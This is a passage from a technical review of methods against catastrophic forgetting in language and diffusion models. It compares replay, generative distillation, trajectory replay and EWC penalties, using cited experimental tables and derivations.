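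When the frozen old model wrote the text, the KL divergence between the old and new models is closely related to the next-token loss. Over whole texts, the divergence is the average of log p_old(x) − log p_new(x) for x drawn from the old model. The first term doesn't depend on the new model, so minimising the divergence is the same as minimising the next-token loss on the old model's samples. The KL version gives a less noisy training signal because, at each position, it uses the old model's probabilities for all possible tokens instead of only the token it sampled.

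Marek and colleagues first trained a model with 2 million parameters on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. Its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed without replay, but replaying examples the model had generated itself prevented any forgetting.

In the main language experiment, a 205-million-parameter model was pretrained on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then finetuned on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Forgetting was measured as the rise in loss on the web text. With λ = 10, the KL penalty gave the least forgetting, whether it used real pretraining text or text the model generated. The next-token loss did only slightly worse. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, learned less than ordinary finetuning and forgot more. The paper plots these results without tabulating them, so the ranking is clearer than the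 exact margins.

These loss measurements deliberately exclude the model's choice of how to begin a text. In the pretrained models, every replayed sequence began with a marker identifying its source. Marek and colleagues explain that a general start marker wouldn't indicate which kind of text to produce, so the loss would rise even if the model had forgotten nothing. Using source markers is a sensible way to measure knowledge of the old text, but it can't show how often the model would write such text without being prompted to.

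The average KL divergence can also stay small despite the same change. In the example at the start of this section, the divergence at the first token is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.999), or about 2.8 nats, but averaged over 1,000 tokens it is only 0.003. Logging the divergence at the opening tokens separately takes almost no extra work.

Replay also requires a model with spare capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which would be about 1.5 to 3 megabytes for their 6-million-parameter model. When they pretrained it on 20 tokens per parameter, it could learn Spanish without getting worse at English. After 17,000 tokens per parameter, it had nearly reached its capacity, and the KL penalty could only improve one language by making the other worse. In models with spare capacity, replay prevented the forgetting that high learning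 rates would otherwise cause, so training could use those rates to reach the target loss much sooner.

The largest test used Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, finetuned on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a hardware description language. Although this is a chat model, it produced documents that looked like pretraining data when given only the start-of-text marker. A KL penalty on these documents almost eliminated the drop in average accuracy on three knowledge benchmarks. The penalty worked equally well on pretraining text from another model family, but training with the next-token loss on that text caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because it taught the model a new distribution. All three benchmarks are multiple-choice, the kind of test on which scores changed least in Joshi and colleagues' experiments.

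Bansal and Sanghavi (2026), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, derive the same next-token objective and provide exact scores. They finetuned OLMo-1B on mathematics problems and compared three sources of extra text:

| Score, % | Old tasks, average | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K (new task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 29.5 | 25.6 | 1.6 |
| Finetuning alone | 23.6 | 11.5 | 29.5 |
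| With pretraining text | 24.7 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| With the model's own answers to the new questions | 25.1 | 14.8 | 19.7 |
| With the model's own unprompted text | 28.2 | 23.2 | 29.3 |

The old model often answers the new questions incorrectly, so training on its answers works against the finetuning. Text it generates without a prompt doesn't have this problem, and an amount equal to 10% of the finetuning set was enough to raise the old-task average to 27.6.

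Synthetic text's advantage over real pretraining text is less general than the averages suggest. The last row shows the result for the best of several amounts of synthetic text. With as much synthetic text as finetuning data, the scores were 27.4 on old tasks and 26.0 on GSM8K, still ahead of pretraining text. But almost all of the lead on old tasks comes from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. Marek and colleagues found real and self-generated text about equally good, so there is little reason to expect synthetic text to do better in general.

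In their second experiment, Bansal and Sanghavi finetuned R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which reasons at length before answering, on medical questions. The average number of times it wrote "Wait", a sign that it was correcting itself, fell from 4.9 to 2.4 per response. Mixing in unprompted text kept the average at 4.2 and raised the average medical score from 48.1% to 52.5%. On a mathematics competition, the model scored 45.0% before finetuning, 35.8% after finetuning without the added text, and 51.7% after finetuning with it. The gain over the original model is surprising, but one year's competition contains few problems.

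### How far the parallel with diffusion models goes

In both families, a few decisions can determine the content while most of the loss comes from the others. The likelihood test for both also gives the model real data from the earlier tasks at every step, which sampling doesn't.

However, the diffusion bound gives errors at high noise a tiny weight, whereas a language model's loss weights every token equally, so only averaging over the text hides an error on the first token. Tokens throughout the text can also strongly affect what follows. If finetuning changes the model's predictions for many of them, as it did with French, the loss on old text can be a good warning of forgetting.

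The biggest difference from diffusion models is that a user can prompt a language model with an opening that the model no longer generates on its own. Palit and colleagues cite work by Kotha and colleagues in which a different prompt restored lost capabilities. The nearest equivalent for a diffusion model is to start from a partly noised old image, which the user must already have. Prompting isn't guaranteed to work, though, since Luo and colleagues found that their model's loss on French rose even when the preceding text was French.

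A simple test is to compare how often the model writes in the old manner after neutral prompts and after prompts that include the first twenty or so tokens of old documents. If it does so only after the second kind, it has mainly become less likely to start that way. If it does so after neither, the next step is to retrain it briefly on some of the old data, holding back the rest for testing.

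## Replaying earlier data during later training

Replay puts earlier tasks back into the training loss using stored or generated examples. It is the natural first countermeasure, but it can fail in the opposite way from finetuning. The model may keep producing the old content but lose fine detail or assign lower likelihood to held-out old images.

### Stored examples and how much they should count

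Zając and colleagues multiplied the average loss on the 200 stored images per task by a replay weight c. An MNIST task has about 12,000 training images, so during task 2 each stored image has a weight of c/200 in the total loss and each new image about 1/12,000. With c = 1, a stored image counts about 60 times as much as a new one, so memorising it lowers the loss considerably.

To check for memorisation, they tracked the task 1 loss separately on stored and held-out images. At timestep 50, the loss on stored images fell sharply after task 1 ended, while the loss on held-out images rose. At timestep 700, they saw no overfitting. They suggest that this is because the loss terms are larger at low noise, so overfitting there reduces the loss more, and because the heavy noise at late timesteps acts as a regulariser.

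A rough calculation supports the second reason. The network can reproduce a stored image from memory only if the noisy input identifies that image. If two stored digits are a squared distance of 400 apart (plausible for pixels scaled from −1 to 1), the noisy input favours the right one by ½ × SNR × 400 nats on average, which is about 6,700 nats at timestep 50 and 1.4 at timestep 700. Picking one image out of 200 takes about ln 200, or 5.3 nats, so at timestep 700 the noisy input doesn't identify the stored image, and the network's best prediction is a blend of many. A blend of 200 digits looks much like a blend of 12,000, which is probably why such a small buffer preserves the content so well.

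With c = 0.01, a stored image counts 0.6 times as much as a new one during task 2. Zając and colleagues report that this weighting solved the overfitting. The weaker replay loss does little harm at low noise, since finetuning barely damages those steps anyway. At high noise, only the stored images are labeled with an old task's number, so the new images probably interfere little with what the network learns for that number. Zając and colleagues report results for only two weights for experience replay, and the best weight presumably depends on the size of the buffer.

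*Understanding Replay Generalization in Continual Learning* (2026) separates two problems with small buffers: the stored examples are a biased sample of the full data, and reusing them repeatedly makes the final model depend on those particular examples. Lowering the weight c should ease the second problem, but it can't make 200 images more representative.

A small replay weight c is also risky in a model that takes no task number or label. *Trajectory Replay* (Palma, Jones and colleagues, 2026) proves that if old data have a share λ of the total weight in the loss, they make up a share λ of an ideally trained model's samples. In an unlabelled model, c = 0.01 would therefore leave old images at about 1% of samples.

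Masip and colleagues, whose models take no labels, avoid this by giving the new data a weight of 1/i during task i and the old data a weight of 1 − 1/i, so that every task ends up with an equal share. But this makes overfitting more likely. By the fifth CIFAR-10 task, each image in a buffer of 100 counts 400 times as much as a new one. These are their results for three buffer sizes, where the size is the total over all earlier tasks:

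| Stored images | Fashion-MNIST: FID | Fashion-MNIST: divergence | CIFAR-10: FID | CIFAR-10: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56.2 | 0.72 | 62.0 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 33.3 | 0.33 | 42.3 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 21.6 | 0.28 | 49.6 | 0.48 |

On Fashion-MNIST, a bigger buffer helps, as expected. On CIFAR-10, increasing the buffer from 100 to 1,000 images made both scores worse, which Masip and colleagues call somewhat surprising. They used three random seeds and didn't measure likelihood, so it is unclear whether overfitting is the cause.

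### Generated examples and how their errors build up

In generative replay, a frozen copy of the earlier model is the "teacher" and the model being trained is the "student". After each task, the student becomes the teacher for the next one.

Masip and colleagues (2023; conference proceedings 2025) tested this on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They divided each dataset into five tasks of two randomly chosen classes. Each batch was half freshly generated images and half new real ones. Running all 1,000 sampling steps for every batch would have been too slow, so the teacher used DDIM with 2 steps on Fashion-MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10, the smallest numbers they tried that gave recognisable objects.

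With so few steps, the replayed images are smooth. If there are two evenly spaced steps, the last one goes from about timestep 500 to a finished image. The network estimates that image from a very noisy input, and the result is close to an average of all the images that would fit that input.

The student then trains on these smooth images as if they were real, so it learns to generate old-task images with little texture. When it becomes the teacher, its samples are smoother still. After five tasks, the task 1 images have been through four rounds of this process.

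Masip and colleagues found that generative replay preserved content better than detail. On Fashion-MNIST, a T-shirt kept its silhouette but lost its finer details and became noisier. On CIFAR-10, a cat became an extremely blurry version of the original. They conclude that replay mainly damages the denoising part of the model, the low-noise steps. Finetuning without replay leaves those steps almost intact. Generative replay also had a worse FID than finetuning on both datasets, as shown earlier.

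Generative replay did much less harm in Zając and colleagues' experiment. They used the slow sampler, stored a fixed set of generated images, and gave the model a task number. Better replay samples probably account for much of the difference, because Masip and colleagues also got much better results when they gave the teacher more sampling steps.

### Generative distillation

Masip and colleagues' remedy changes only the target that the student has to match. Call the teacher's noise prediction eps_old and the student's eps_net. During task i, each training step goes as follows:

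1. Take a real image x_0 from the new task.
2. Draw two timesteps at random, t for the new image and s for the replayed one.
3. Draw separate Gaussian noise for each.
4. Add noise to x_0 up to level t, giving x_t.
5. Have the teacher generate an image from pure noise in N DDIM steps, then add noise to it up to level s, giving y_s.
6. Take a gradient step on the student's parameters to reduce

(1/i) × || eps − eps_net(x_t, t) ||² + (1 − 1/i) × λ × || eps_old(y_s, s) − eps_net(y_s, s) ||²

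The first term is the ordinary loss on the new task. In ordinary generative replay, the second term would compare the student's prediction with the noise actually added to the generated image. Here it compares that prediction with the teacher's. (This λ only balances the sizes of the two terms.)

Each noise target corresponds to a clean image, by the same formula that DDIM uses. If the target is the noise actually added, the clean image is the generated image itself, and the student learns to reproduce its blur. If the target is the teacher's prediction, the clean image is the teacher's estimate from that noisy input. A flawed replay image still affects the noisy inputs on which the two networks are compared, but the student is no longer trained to reproduce it.

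Matching the teacher at every noise level also preserves both the blending of old images at high noise, which steers sampling towards the old classes, and the ability to restore detail at low noise. If the student matched the teacher at every point along a sampling path, DDIM would produce the same image from the same starting noise with either model. The teacher's predictions also vary less as targets than the noise actually added, because they are fixed for each input while the added noise is random.

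On Fashion-MNIST, distillation reduced FID from 211.8 to 23.5 and the class-frequency divergence from 3.39 to 0.25. On CIFAR-10, FID fell from 96.4 to 42.3 and the divergence from 0.74 to 0.15. The scores with distillation are much closer to those of joint training.

Distillation adds only one extra pass through the teacher to ordinary generative replay. On an older consumer graphics card, a CIFAR-10 training step took 1,993 milliseconds with distillation, 1,882 with ordinary generative replay, and 383 with finetuning, so nearly all the time added over finetuning is spent generating the images.

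### More sampling steps, or none at all

Masip and colleagues varied the number of DDIM steps the teacher used. They also tried two versions of distillation without generated images. One used the new task's images as inputs, and the other used pure Gaussian noise at every timestep, including those where the network normally receives an almost clean image.

| | Fashion-MNIST: FID | Fashion-MNIST: divergence | CIFAR-10: FID | CIFAR-10: divergence |
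|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative replay, 2 steps | 211.8 | 3.39 | 166.7 | 1.45 |
| Generative replay, 10 steps | 121.4 | 0.98 | 96.4 | 0.74 |
| Generative replay, 100 steps | 57.5 | 0.61 | 66.5 | 0.43 |
| Distillation, 2 steps | 23.5 | 0.25 | 48.8 | 0.69 |
| Distillation, 10 steps | 20.3 | 0.13 | 42.3 | 0.15 |
| Distillation, 100 steps | 23.7 | 0.12 | 30.5 | 0.27 |
| Distillation on new images | 65.0 | 0.37 | 62.1 | 0.49 |
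| Distillation on pure noise | 38.9 | 0.85 | 51.4 | 0.75 |

Generative replay improves a lot with more steps, but its FID with 100 steps is still worse than distillation's with 2 steps on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, generative replay with 100 steps has an FID of 66.5, which is worse than finetuning's 55.8. Distillation with 100 steps roughly matches joint training's FID of 31.9 on CIFAR-10, but doesn't match its class coverage.

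The two-step CIFAR-10 result is good evidence for the explanation above. The two-step samples are noisy and unrecognisable, so a student trained on them as if they were real data would learn nothing useful. With distillation, the same inputs gave an FID of 48.8, compared with 166.7 without it.

Using pure noise as input goes further, since none of the student's inputs resemble old images. It beats 100-step generative replay on FID but has worse class coverage on both datasets. Masip and colleagues saw these models drift towards the current task's classes, possibly because the inputs don't match the images the model has to handle. Training on the teacher's outputs therefore seems to preserve much of the image quality with almost any input, while the balance of classes depends more on realistic inputs.

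To choose λ, they trained on the whole Fashion-MNIST sequence with 13 different values and kept the one with the best final FID, 0.75. Someone whose tasks arrive one at a time can't do that. Reassuringly, the same value worked on CIFAR-10. The runs were also short, with 157,000 updates over all five CIFAR-10 tasks compared with 800,000 for the original model of Ho and colleagues.

### Replaying unfinished samples

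Palma and colleagues follow the same protocol and add a harder test, ImageNet-100 split into three tasks of 33 or 34 classes each. The model for this test works on compressed codes and takes a class label. They also propose trajectory replay, a variant for flow matching. The frozen model starts from noise but stops at a random point along the way, and the student learns to match the direction the frozen model would take from there. This needs about half as many sampling steps on average, and no finished picture enters the training data.

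| FID after the last task | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 12.5 | 25.9 | 50.7 |
| Diffusion, finetuning | 67.7 | 53.6 | 105.8 |
| Diffusion, generative replay | 184.9 | 84.3 | 106.3 |
| Diffusion, generative distillation | 25.5 | 38.5 | 85.5 |
| Flow, generative replay | 63.9 | 92.4 | 91.3 |
| Flow, trajectory replay | 22.1 | 38.6 | 70.4 |

The replay rows for flow models use weights that give every task an equal share. Palma and colleagues get a better score on CIFAR-10, 31.4, by choosing the weight after each task. However, they choose it using validation data from the old tasks, which someone who can't store old data wouldn't have.

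Distillation's advantage over generative replay is well supported here, including on ImageNet-100, where generative replay did no better than finetuning. Trajectory replay clearly outperforms distillation only on ImageNet-100. That comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the replay method, because one method uses flow matching and the other uses diffusion.

Generative distillation did well on all three sets of everyday images, but on microscopy images it was the weakest replay method and did worse than plain finetuning. Palma and colleagues trained on three batches of cell images that differed in staining and imaging conditions but covered the same 1,071 genetic treatments. Trajectory replay reached an FID of 17.2 over all three batches, against 22.2 for generative replay with flow matching. Almost all the gain was on the oldest batch, where trajectory replay stayed near 40 and generative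 replay had an FID of about 71. Distillation therefore needs testing on the data at hand before anyone relies on it.

### Which examples to replay

Most of these experiments choose the replayed images at random. Takeda, Oizumi and Karakida (2026), in *Continual Learning in Modern Hopfield Networks with an Application to Diffusion Models*, ask whether some images need replay more than others. A Hopfield network stores patterns and recalls the nearest one from a damaged input. Its modern form assigns every possible image x an energy, given the stored images x_1 to x_N:

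E(x) = −(1/β) × log [ sum over i of exp(β × x_i · x) ] + ½ ||x||²

Here x_i · x is the dot product and β controls how sharply the energy responds to a close match. The energy is low where stored images cluster and high near an isolated one. If all the stored images have the same length, low energy corresponds to high density under a model that places a small Gaussian around each image. An ideal diffusion model trained on exactly those images would learn this distribution at a given noise level.

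Takeda and colleagues define forgetting at x as the rise in the energy at x when the new task's images replace the old ones. If the number of images is fixed, a rise of ΔE multiplies the density at x by exp(−β × ΔE). This definition covers only the forgetting that would follow from a perfect fit to the new data, not any caused by gradient descent or parameter sharing.

In a simple case, the old images are a cluster of equally similar images plus one outlier unrelated to them, and the new task is a small random rotation of all of them. The outlier's energy then provably rises more than a cluster member's, because the cluster member's neighbours still help keep its energy low after the rotation.

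The theorem guarantees a difference, but it can be small. In their summary of the idea, Takeda and colleagues describe the outlier's rise as much larger, but their formula makes it only about 9% larger with the settings of their synthetic test (12 cluster images in 50 dimensions, a similarity of 0.35 and β = 8). As β grows, the two rises become almost equal.

The next experiments used real diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, first on five animal classes and then on the vehicles and frogs. One model was Stable Diffusion v1.5, finetuned on both tasks, and the other was a pixel model trained from scratch. After the second task, each model denoised heavily noised images from the first task, and the squared error was measured for each image. Images with higher energy had larger errors in both models, and in a third experiment where the second task was MNIST rotated by 30 degrees.

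This is weaker evidence of forgetting than it looks, because the score is the error after the second task rather than the increase since the first. Some of the pattern may arise because unusual images are always harder to restore. The test also starts from a real old image, noised to timestep 400 for the pixel model. A CIFAR-10 sample's class is largely settled by that point in generation, so the test gives little evidence about whether the model would still generate such an image from scratch.

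The replay experiment avoids the first problem because it compares models with and without replay. Takeda and colleagues stored 5,000 of the 25,000 old images, choosing the highest-energy images, the lowest-energy images, or a random set. Replaying high-energy images produced large improvements on a narrow group of similarly unusual images, while replaying low-energy images produced smaller improvements across many typical ones. In the pixel model, the high-energy buffer reduced total error the most, followed by the random buffer and then the low-energy one.

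Their theory explains this by splitting the benefit of a replayed image into two factors: how much the model would otherwise have forgotten the target image, and how close the replayed image is to it. In the simple case, replaying an image recovers about half of its own energy rise. Replaying another image from its cluster recovers a fraction of about exp(−β(1 − similarity)), which is 0.6% with the settings above.

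A buffer made only of outliers would skew the model's samples, though. Palma and colleagues found that a model's samples follow the data it trains on, so a model that replays only unusual cats learns to generate unusual cats. Reconstruction error wouldn't reveal this, but FID or inspecting the samples probably would. A mixture of random and high-energy images seems safer until someone has measured the samples directly.

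*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay* (2025) describes teaching Stable Diffusion five objects and animals in turn. Replaying randomly selected stored codes worked better than replaying those most similar to the current batch, and kept image alignment, a measure of resemblance to the reference pictures, at 77.59% for the first concept. Replaying stored codes also beat replaying stored images, even with a much smaller buffer. This is surprising because the encoder was frozen, so each image should give the same code every time. Saving memory can't explain the result, so some other difference between the two training setups may be involved.

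### Forgetting and model collapse

The blur that builds up under generative replay resembles model collapse, in which generative models deteriorate because they train on the output of earlier models. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, attribute forgetting to interference between tasks and model collapse to recycling generated data. This distinction is useful, although they associate forgetting mainly with classifiers, which the experiments on generative models contradict.

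Sample quality can collapse even without a new task. Zverev, Koepke and Henriques (2025), in *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond*, trained a diffusion model and a GAN on photographs of 102 kinds of flower, then repeatedly retrained each one on its own samples. FID rose from stage to stage, until by that measure the samples were as far from the real flowers as CIFAR-10 images are. The labels deteriorated faster than the images. Classifiers trained on each stage's labelled samples fell almost to chance accuracy on real flowers within a few stages.

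The same design gives anyone using generative replay a good control, which is to run the replay rounds with no new data and compare the result with the ordinary sequence. Quality lost in both runs is collapse, and any further loss when new tasks are present is more likely to be forgetting. Masip and colleagues didn't run this control, but their results are consistent with collapse causing part of the loss, since generative replay improved greatly when the teacher's samples got better, even though the new tasks stayed the same.

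Zverev and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable. Other work suggests that a continuing supply of real data can help. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies diffusion models that train in each round on a mix of fresh real data and their own samples. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the same setup and reports that earlier studies of such mixtures disagree. In some, a small share of synthetic data did serious damage, while in others, real data reduced or completely prevented collapse. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) also cites work that prevents collapse by accumulating data from round to round instead of replacing it.

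This reassurance doesn't apply to generative replay. New real images arrive with every task, but none belong to the old tasks, so α is zero for those tasks from task 2 onwards. In the terms of *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026), the old tasks are in the synthetic-only setting, where theory most firmly predicts collapse. However, a sequence of five tasks has only four rounds, which limits the damage. Keeping even a few real images of each old task would raise α above zero, but reusing the same few images every time would risk overfitting.

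### Choosing between the methods

Storage is rarely a good reason to avoid replaying real examples when training small models. A thousand CIFAR-10 images take up about 3 megabytes uncompressed, while the frozen copy of the model that generative replay needs has 35.7 million parameters, or about 143 megabytes at four bytes each. For larger images, a latent diffusion model can use stored latent codes instead of pixels. Each Stable Diffusion code has 16,384 values, compared with 786,432 for a 512 × 512 colour image.

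Privacy and permission are good reasons not to keep earlier training data. *LibContinual* (2025), a software library for continual learning, describes replay as a trade-off between memory, privacy risk and how well the model learns. Replaying samples from a frozen copy of the old model doesn't guarantee privacy, because the model can reproduce images it has memorised. A compromise is to keep only the earlier conditioning inputs and generate the outputs with the old model, as *Stabilizing language models under continual learning via condition-anchored distillation* (2026) proposes for prompts.

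Stored examples also take less compute, since they need no sampling. In Masip and colleagues' timings, a training step with generative replay took 2.6 times as long as a finetuning step on Fashion-MNIST and 4.9 times as long on CIFAR-10. Extrapolation from those figures suggests that with 100 teacher steps, a CIFAR-10 update would take roughly 30 times as long. If images must be generated, distillation is a better use of the time than extra sampling steps. Wang, Gupta and colleagues combine distillation with EWC.

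Each choice calls for a different check:

| Method | Most likely failure | Where it should show |
|---|---|---|
| Stored images, high weight | Overfitting or copying | BPD and low-noise loss on held-out old images; nearest-neighbour check |
| Stored images, low weight, no labels | Old images become rare | Class coverage |
| Generated images | Blur that grows with every task | FID; low-noise loss on held-out old images |
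| Generative distillation | Drift towards the newest classes | Class coverage |

The second row follows from the mixture result rather than from an experiment. For generated images, the effect on low-noise loss is also inferred, because Masip and colleagues measured FID and class coverage but not likelihood.

Denoising loss and likelihood can't be measured on an earlier task if none of its images may be kept, because both need real data. FID needs only the mean and covariance of the real images' features, and class coverage needs only a classifier and the old class frequencies. Saving these before deleting the images makes it possible to measure FID and class coverage after training on later tasks.

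## Limiting how far the parameters move

Training can restrict how far the parameters move from the values that worked on earlier tasks, instead of replaying earlier data. The L2 penalty in Zając and colleagues' experiment restricted every parameter equally, and on Fashion-MNIST it hindered learning new tasks about as much as it prevented forgetting old ones. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, restricts a parameter more if the earlier tasks depend on it more.

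### Where the EWC penalty comes from

Let θ be the model's parameters, θ* their values at the end of the old task, and δ = θ − θ*. Near θ*, the old task's loss is approximately

L_old(θ) ≈ L_old(θ*) + slope · δ + ½ δᵀ H δ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. If training reached a minimum, the slope is zero and the quadratic term gives the damage. H is expensive to compute, so EWC replaces it with the Fisher information matrix F, the average of g gᵀ, where g is the gradient of one item's log-likelihood. As *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) puts it, this matrix measures how sensitive the model's likelihood is to changes in the parameters. Training on the new task then minimises

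L_new(θ) + (λ/2) (θ − θ*)ᵀ F (θ − θ*)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Rethinking Quantum Continual Learning with Quantum Fisher Information* (2026) reaches the same formula through Bayes' rule. What the model learned from the old data acts as a prior for the new task, and EWC approximates that prior by a Gaussian centred on θ*. The derivation either ignores the curvature of the original prior or absorbs it into λ.

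F has one entry for every pair of parameters. For the 35.7-million-parameter CIFAR-10 model of Masip and colleagues, that would be about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ entries, or five petabytes. Most implementations therefore keep only the diagonal:

(λ/2) × sum over i of F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

This diagonal version ignores correlations between parameters, and its results depend heavily on tuning, as *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) points out. Suppose a network's output depends only on the sum of 1,000 weights, so that every entry of F is 1. Raising all the weights by d changes the sum by 1,000d, and the full quadratic term is 1,000,000d². The diagonal gives 1,000d², a thousand times too small. Raising one weight by d and lowering another by d doesn't change the output, but the diagonal penalty is still 2d².

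### A nearly rank-one Fisher matrix

Wang, Gupta and colleagues found that diffusion models have a simple structure that the diagonal misses. Rearranging the noising formula gives the ideal noise prediction:

[ x_t − sqrt(abar_t) × (average clean image that fits x_t) ] / sqrt(1 − abar_t)

At high noise, abar_t is close to zero, so the network can do well by copying its input with a slight rescaling. If the network behaves like a linear map at these steps, they argue, every training image pulls that map towards the same target. The gradients from different images then lie along one line and differ only in length. A matrix built from such gradients has rank one, so it represents curvature in only one direction.

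The direction is that of the mean gradient, μ, so the penalty for one earlier task becomes

(λ/2) × c × ( μ · (θ − θ*) )², with c = average of (μ · g)² / ||μ||⁴

Only movement along μ adds to the penalty. Like the diagonal version, it requires storing two model-sized vectors for each earlier task.

Wang, Gupta and colleagues tested the argument with a diffusion model trained on MNIST and small enough for its full Fisher matrix to fit in a graphics card's memory. They took 1,024 samples at each of nine timesteps. The ratio of the second-largest eigenvalue to the largest, which would be zero for an exactly rank-one matrix, was below 0.4 at step 100 and fell to 0.022 at step 700. The mean gradients at different timesteps also pointed in similar directions, so the practical method uses one μ averaged over all timesteps.

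They then measured each approximation's error relative to the size of the full matrix. The rank-one version was more accurate at the middle and late timesteps. The diagonal's error was close to 1 at every timestep, where 1 is the error from replacing the matrix with zeros. This confirms that nearly all of the matrix lies off the diagonal, but it is weaker evidence against the diagonal approximation than it seems, because the diagonal in the example with 1,000 weights also has an error close to 1 (0.9995).

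The structure was more pronounced in larger networks, although all three networks tested were small. It was much weaker in a variational autoencoder, where the largest eigenvalue was about 50% of the total, against roughly 99% in the diffusion model at late timesteps. Reducing the weight of the autoencoder's KL term a thousandfold raised that share to 85%. The result therefore seems to depend on training with squared error and may not hold for other families of generative models.

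### What the rank-one penalty preserves

The main experiments used the five-task and 20-task sequences described earlier, with and without generative distillation on replayed samples. Each cell lists the average final FID, followed by the forgetting score.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 32 × 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 2.6 | 5.7 | 23.3 | 11.7 |
| Finetuning | 102.6, 93.7 | 104.0, 88.0 | 115.4, 72.5 | 265.9, 67.9 |
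| Diagonal EWC | 62.2, 51.1 | 99.9, 81.7 | 128.6, 74.4 | 86.1, 34.2 |
| Rank-one EWC | 65.2, 58.3 | 96.9, 82.1 | 120.0, 77.4 | 74.3, 41.3 |
| Distillation | 10.1, 2.3 | 19.1, 3.9 | 61.2, 16.6 | 69.0, 46.2 |
| Distillation and diagonal EWC | 14.3, 5.2 | 27.7, 9.1 | 72.6, 17.9 | 73.8, 25.8 |
| Distillation and rank-one EWC | 7.6, 0.6 | 15.4, 0.9 | 50.5, 7.4 | 48.5, 15.2 |

Neither penalty prevents forgetting without distillation. On CIFAR-10, both leave the model slightly worse than plain finetuning. Wang, Gupta and colleagues suggest that the best parameters for different tasks lie far apart, so holding the model near one task's solution keeps it away from the next task's. Distillation would then help by steering training towards parameters that suit both tasks. ImageNet is a partial exception, since rank-one EWC alone scores almost as well there as distillation alone.

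Adding the rank-one penalty to distillation improves both forgetting and average FID on every dataset, while the diagonal penalty worsens average FID on every dataset. On ImageNet, rank-one EWC cuts forgetting from 46.2 to 15.2, but the 46.2 has a standard error of 12.9 over three seeds. Average FID is better evidence because it falls from 69.0 to 48.5 with standard errors of about 2. With distillation alone, samples grew noisier over the sequence of tasks, while rank-one EWC kept objects sharp. Even so, an average FID of 48.5 is about four times that of joint training.

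The comparison may be unfair to the diagonal penalty, which might have done better if its weight had been tuned separately. The experiments used a penalty weight of λ = 15,000 throughout, but the same λ can restrict the model very differently under the two approximations. They also used a lot of replay, with 5,000 generated images per class on the smaller datasets, about as many as in the original training data.

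Using more directions did not improve FID. With distillation, approximations of rank two to five gave an FID of 55.6 to 60.4 on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.5 for the mean gradient. A higher rank should in principle capture more of the matrix, but Wang, Gupta and colleagues suspect that the iterative method they used to find these directions did not converge reliably.

EWC generally works less well on longer task sequences, because the penalties accumulate while the network stays the same size. *NORACL* (2026) goes through the original derivation for a simple linear network, in which the share of a new task's information that the network can store falls as a power of the number of tasks.

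### The linearity assumption

The proof that the gradients line up has a gap. If the network is a matrix A and its target is γ times the input x, the gradient from one sample is proportional to (A − γI) x xᵀ. The proof replaces x xᵀ with the squared length of x times the identity matrix, which has the right form on average for inputs that are almost pure noise but is wrong for a single sample. For an unrestricted matrix and a 1,024-pixel image, the cosine similarity between one sample's gradient and the mean would be about 1/sqrt(1,024), or 0.03.

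The measured gradients do align, so the conclusion may hold for another reason. One possible reason is convolution, which applies the same small set of weights to every part of an image. Each gradient then averages over about a thousand positions, which could make x xᵀ behave much as the proof assumes. Wang, Gupta and colleagues call for tests on more architectures.

EWC's derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the mean gradient of the training loss is zero and has no direction. A penalty built from the mean gradient therefore needs a network that has nearly converged but still has a consistent gradient. It seems worth checking how stable that gradient's direction is near the end of training before relying on it.

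### Whether the penalty protects content

A penalty based on likelihood may protect detail better than content, though the mathematics only suggests this effect and these experiments did not measure it. For a small parameter change δ, ½ δᵀ F δ with the exact Fisher matrix F approximates the KL divergence from the old model to the new one. By the mixture bound, that divergence can stay below 14 nats even when old images fall to one sample in a million. The quadratic approximation may not hold for such a large change, but the penalty has no separate term for how often old images appear.

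Using the denoising loss instead of the likelihood only partly solves this. With squared error, the gradient is the network's error multiplied by the sensitivity of its output to the parameters. At high noise, copying the input already makes the error small, so those steps contribute little to F even if the sensitivity is high. Consistent with this, Wang, Gupta and colleagues found that the eigenvalues shrink as the timestep increases.

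*Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) warns that implementations use the name "Fisher" for several quantities that are not interchangeable, including some based on observed data and others on the model's own samples.

The rank-one argument drops the average clean image from the ideal prediction because that term is small at high noise, but it is the only term that depends on the content of the old images. A finetuned network could therefore keep copying its input correctly while its average image drifted towards the new task. Rank-one EWC fails without distillation, which is consistent with this drift but equally consistent with the tasks' best parameters lying far apart.

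This concern has limits, because joint training uses the same denoising loss and still learns the content well. A small contribution from the high-noise steps can therefore be enough when it comes from real old images. Distillation supplies something similar, which may be why the combination works. A direct test would compute F from the high-noise steps alone, rescale it, and compare the results with ordinary EWC on class coverage and on the loss at those steps.

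### Adapters for concepts learned one after another

Text-to-image models are usually too large to retrain for every new face, pet or style. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a pretrained weight matrix W_0 alone and learns a small addition to it:

W = W_0 + A B

For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and a rank of 16, A and B together contain 32,000 numbers, compared with a million in the full matrix. Keeping a separate adapter for each concept would prevent forgetting, but if a user wants a picture of two people the model learned separately, both adapters must be active at once, and their changes can interfere with each other.

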